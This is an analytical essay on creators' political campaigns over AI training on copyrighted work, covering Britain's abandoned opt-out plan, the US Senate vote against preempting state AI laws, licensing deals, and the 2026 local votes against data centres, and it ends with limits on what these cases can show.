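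### Britain's opt-out

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted work for commercial purposes unless its owner opted out. Ministers hoped this would attract developers and that a transparency rule would help creators keep track of their work. Creators would still have faced the practical difficulties of opting out that the Sony researchers described.

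The artists' campaign made theft its central accusation. On the day the consultation closed in February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios. Its track titles, read in order, form the sentence "The British Government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". National newspapers, which had their own stake in the outcome because AI companies also train on journalism, ran a joint campaign the same day. In May, Elton John told the BBC that the plan amounted to "thievery on a high scale".

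The campaign also appealed to sovereignty. More than 400 artists and creative businesses, including Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa, signed an open letter that month warning against giving work away to a few powerful overseas technology companies. About half a year later, Diffusion tested a copyright message that also combined the theft argument with a reference to American firms, which makes the message hard to interpret. Some of the survey's respondents had presumably heard that combination before.

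Beeban Kidron, a film director, leading campaigner for children's online safety and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed copyright amendments to a data bill that the government wanted to pass for other reasons. Her May 2025 version would have required AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords voted for it by 272 to 125 on 12 May. The government argued that it should finish its consultation before settling one part of the question, and used its large majority in the House of Commons to remove the amendment. The Lords put new versions back more than once but gave way in June, as the unelected chamber usually does.

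The Data (Use and Access) Act therefore became law without the disclosure rule, though ministers conceded an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI, both due within nine months. Kidron's supporters included Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, but this is weak evidence that the theft argument crosses party lines. Opposition parties gain from defeating a government on an issue Elton John has campaigned on, whatever they think about copyright. The Conservatives had themselves proposed an even broader exception for AI training when they were in government in 2022, and dropped it after objections from the music industry.

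Ministers then slowly changed their position. *Dream Machine*, a book on AI and the creative industries (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), reports that about 8,900 consultation responses, or 88%, favoured licensing in every case, while about 300 favoured the government's plan. The respondents were self-selected.

Those numbers probably worked as a display of organisation. In March 2026 the government published the promised report, abandoned the opt-out as its preferred option, and proposed no immediate change to copyright law. That left the artists with the same law, which they say already forbids unlicensed training, and no new way to find out whether a company has broken it.

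The copyright dispute helped delay other AI legislation. In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had postponed a planned bill on the most powerful AI models by at least a year so that they could write a broader one that also covered copyright. People who wanted safety testing therefore had to wait, although they had no direct interest in the dispute.

### Copyright protection or AI regulation

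Creators' arguments contributed to one broad result, the Senate's vote to strike out the ban. Blackburn's change of mind was central to that vote, which preserved state laws on discrimination, self-driving vehicles and chatbots as well as on voices. But the vote only left existing powers in place. When creators asked for new rules, they wanted them to cover their own work, and lawmakers responded, if at all, with rules about replicas.

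Blocking a proposal is usually easier than passing one, because people can oppose the same clause for different reasons. In July 2025, dockworkers, governors and songwriters did not need to agree on what is wrong with AI to do this. To pass a proposal, they would have needed to agree on that, or at least on a bill.

A licensing deal has a good chance of satisfying companies that own large catalogues and ending their part in the alliance. Universal Music sued the song generator Udio, then settled in October 2025 and agreed to license its music to the company. Creative workers are not generally hostile to the technology. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite a survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries by Adobe, which sells AI tools, in which 86% said they used generative AI. Creators who use these tools every week and want payment for training have no obvious reason to keep campaigning once they are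 paid.

Experiments on moral arguments suggest that people become a little less willing to compromise when they see an issue as a matter of right and wrong. In January 2026 nearly 800 creators signed a declaration with the line "Stealing our work is not innovation". Yet two months later, leading creators' organisations welcomed a plan written by people who believe that what the declaration called stealing is legal. Organisations have lawyers, members who need income and a place in negotiations to protect, so their members' moral views may restrain them less than the experiments suggest. Members could still object afterwards. Some artists told Lovato and colleagues that they did not want companies to profit from their work at all, and a collective licence would not give them what they wanted.

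The two offers made to creators give a rough idea of what it would take for them to stop defending state AI laws. In June 2025 Cruz offered an exemption that opponents said would not hold up in court, and the Writers Guild of America East urged senators to remove the ban. In March 2026 the White House offered a new federal right over voices and likenesses and kept Congress out of the training dispute, and several creative groups approved. That offer gave the most to actors and singers and the least to novelists and illustrators, so a settlement could divide creators from one another as well as from child-safety groups. If the White House had also proposed mandatory payment for training, creators would have had even less reason to defend unrelated state laws.

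Campaigners for broader regulation could partly protect themselves against this by asking creators' groups to support a disclosure rule that serves both sides, since auditors and authors both need to know what went into a model. A creators' group has the most reason to agree before it has its own deal.

### The data centre ballots

On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count as reported by Political Wire. Opponents won all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that they campaigned on electricity bills, water use and air pollution, objections that do not depend on the claim that AI companies stole anything.

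These voters had advantages that the artists lacked. They could see the site, the bill came to their own homes, and a majority could settle the matter in a day without having to persuade a senator or minister. The White House plan leaves state zoning laws alone, so the movement could keep using zoning, its main tool, under federal preemption. Its wins were also narrow, because a town that refuses a data centre has not regulated AI, and the developer may build elsewhere.

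### Why these cases cannot isolate a frame

The ballot measures and the copyright fights differed in the question, the voters, the opponents and the remedy. Any of these could explain the different results, so the comparison doesn't show that arguments about bills and pollution work better than the theft argument. Testing that would require an experiment that changed only the argument and held the rest constant. Comparing towns where campaigners may have stressed different harms would reveal little either, because 40 of the 41 contests were wins and the outcomes barely varied.

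Each case involved several arguments at once. Blackburn named children, singers and the states in the same speech, and the music industry employs many voters in the senator's home state, Tennessee. Blackburn would have had a strong reason to protect the state's songwriters even if they had never used the word "theft". Campaigners also choose arguments they expect a particular politician to like, so an argument may appear in a successful campaign because the politician already agreed with it.

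Senators' public reasons are weak evidence of their private ones. Ninety-nine senators voted the same way, some because they wanted states to regulate AI, some to please a governor, and some, like Cruz, after their side had already lost. A researcher with the Republican leaders' private vote counts from before and after Blackburn's reversal could measure how much her decision mattered. The counts would not show whether the ELVIS Act, the bereaved parents or the governors led her to reverse, and Blackburn may well not know either.
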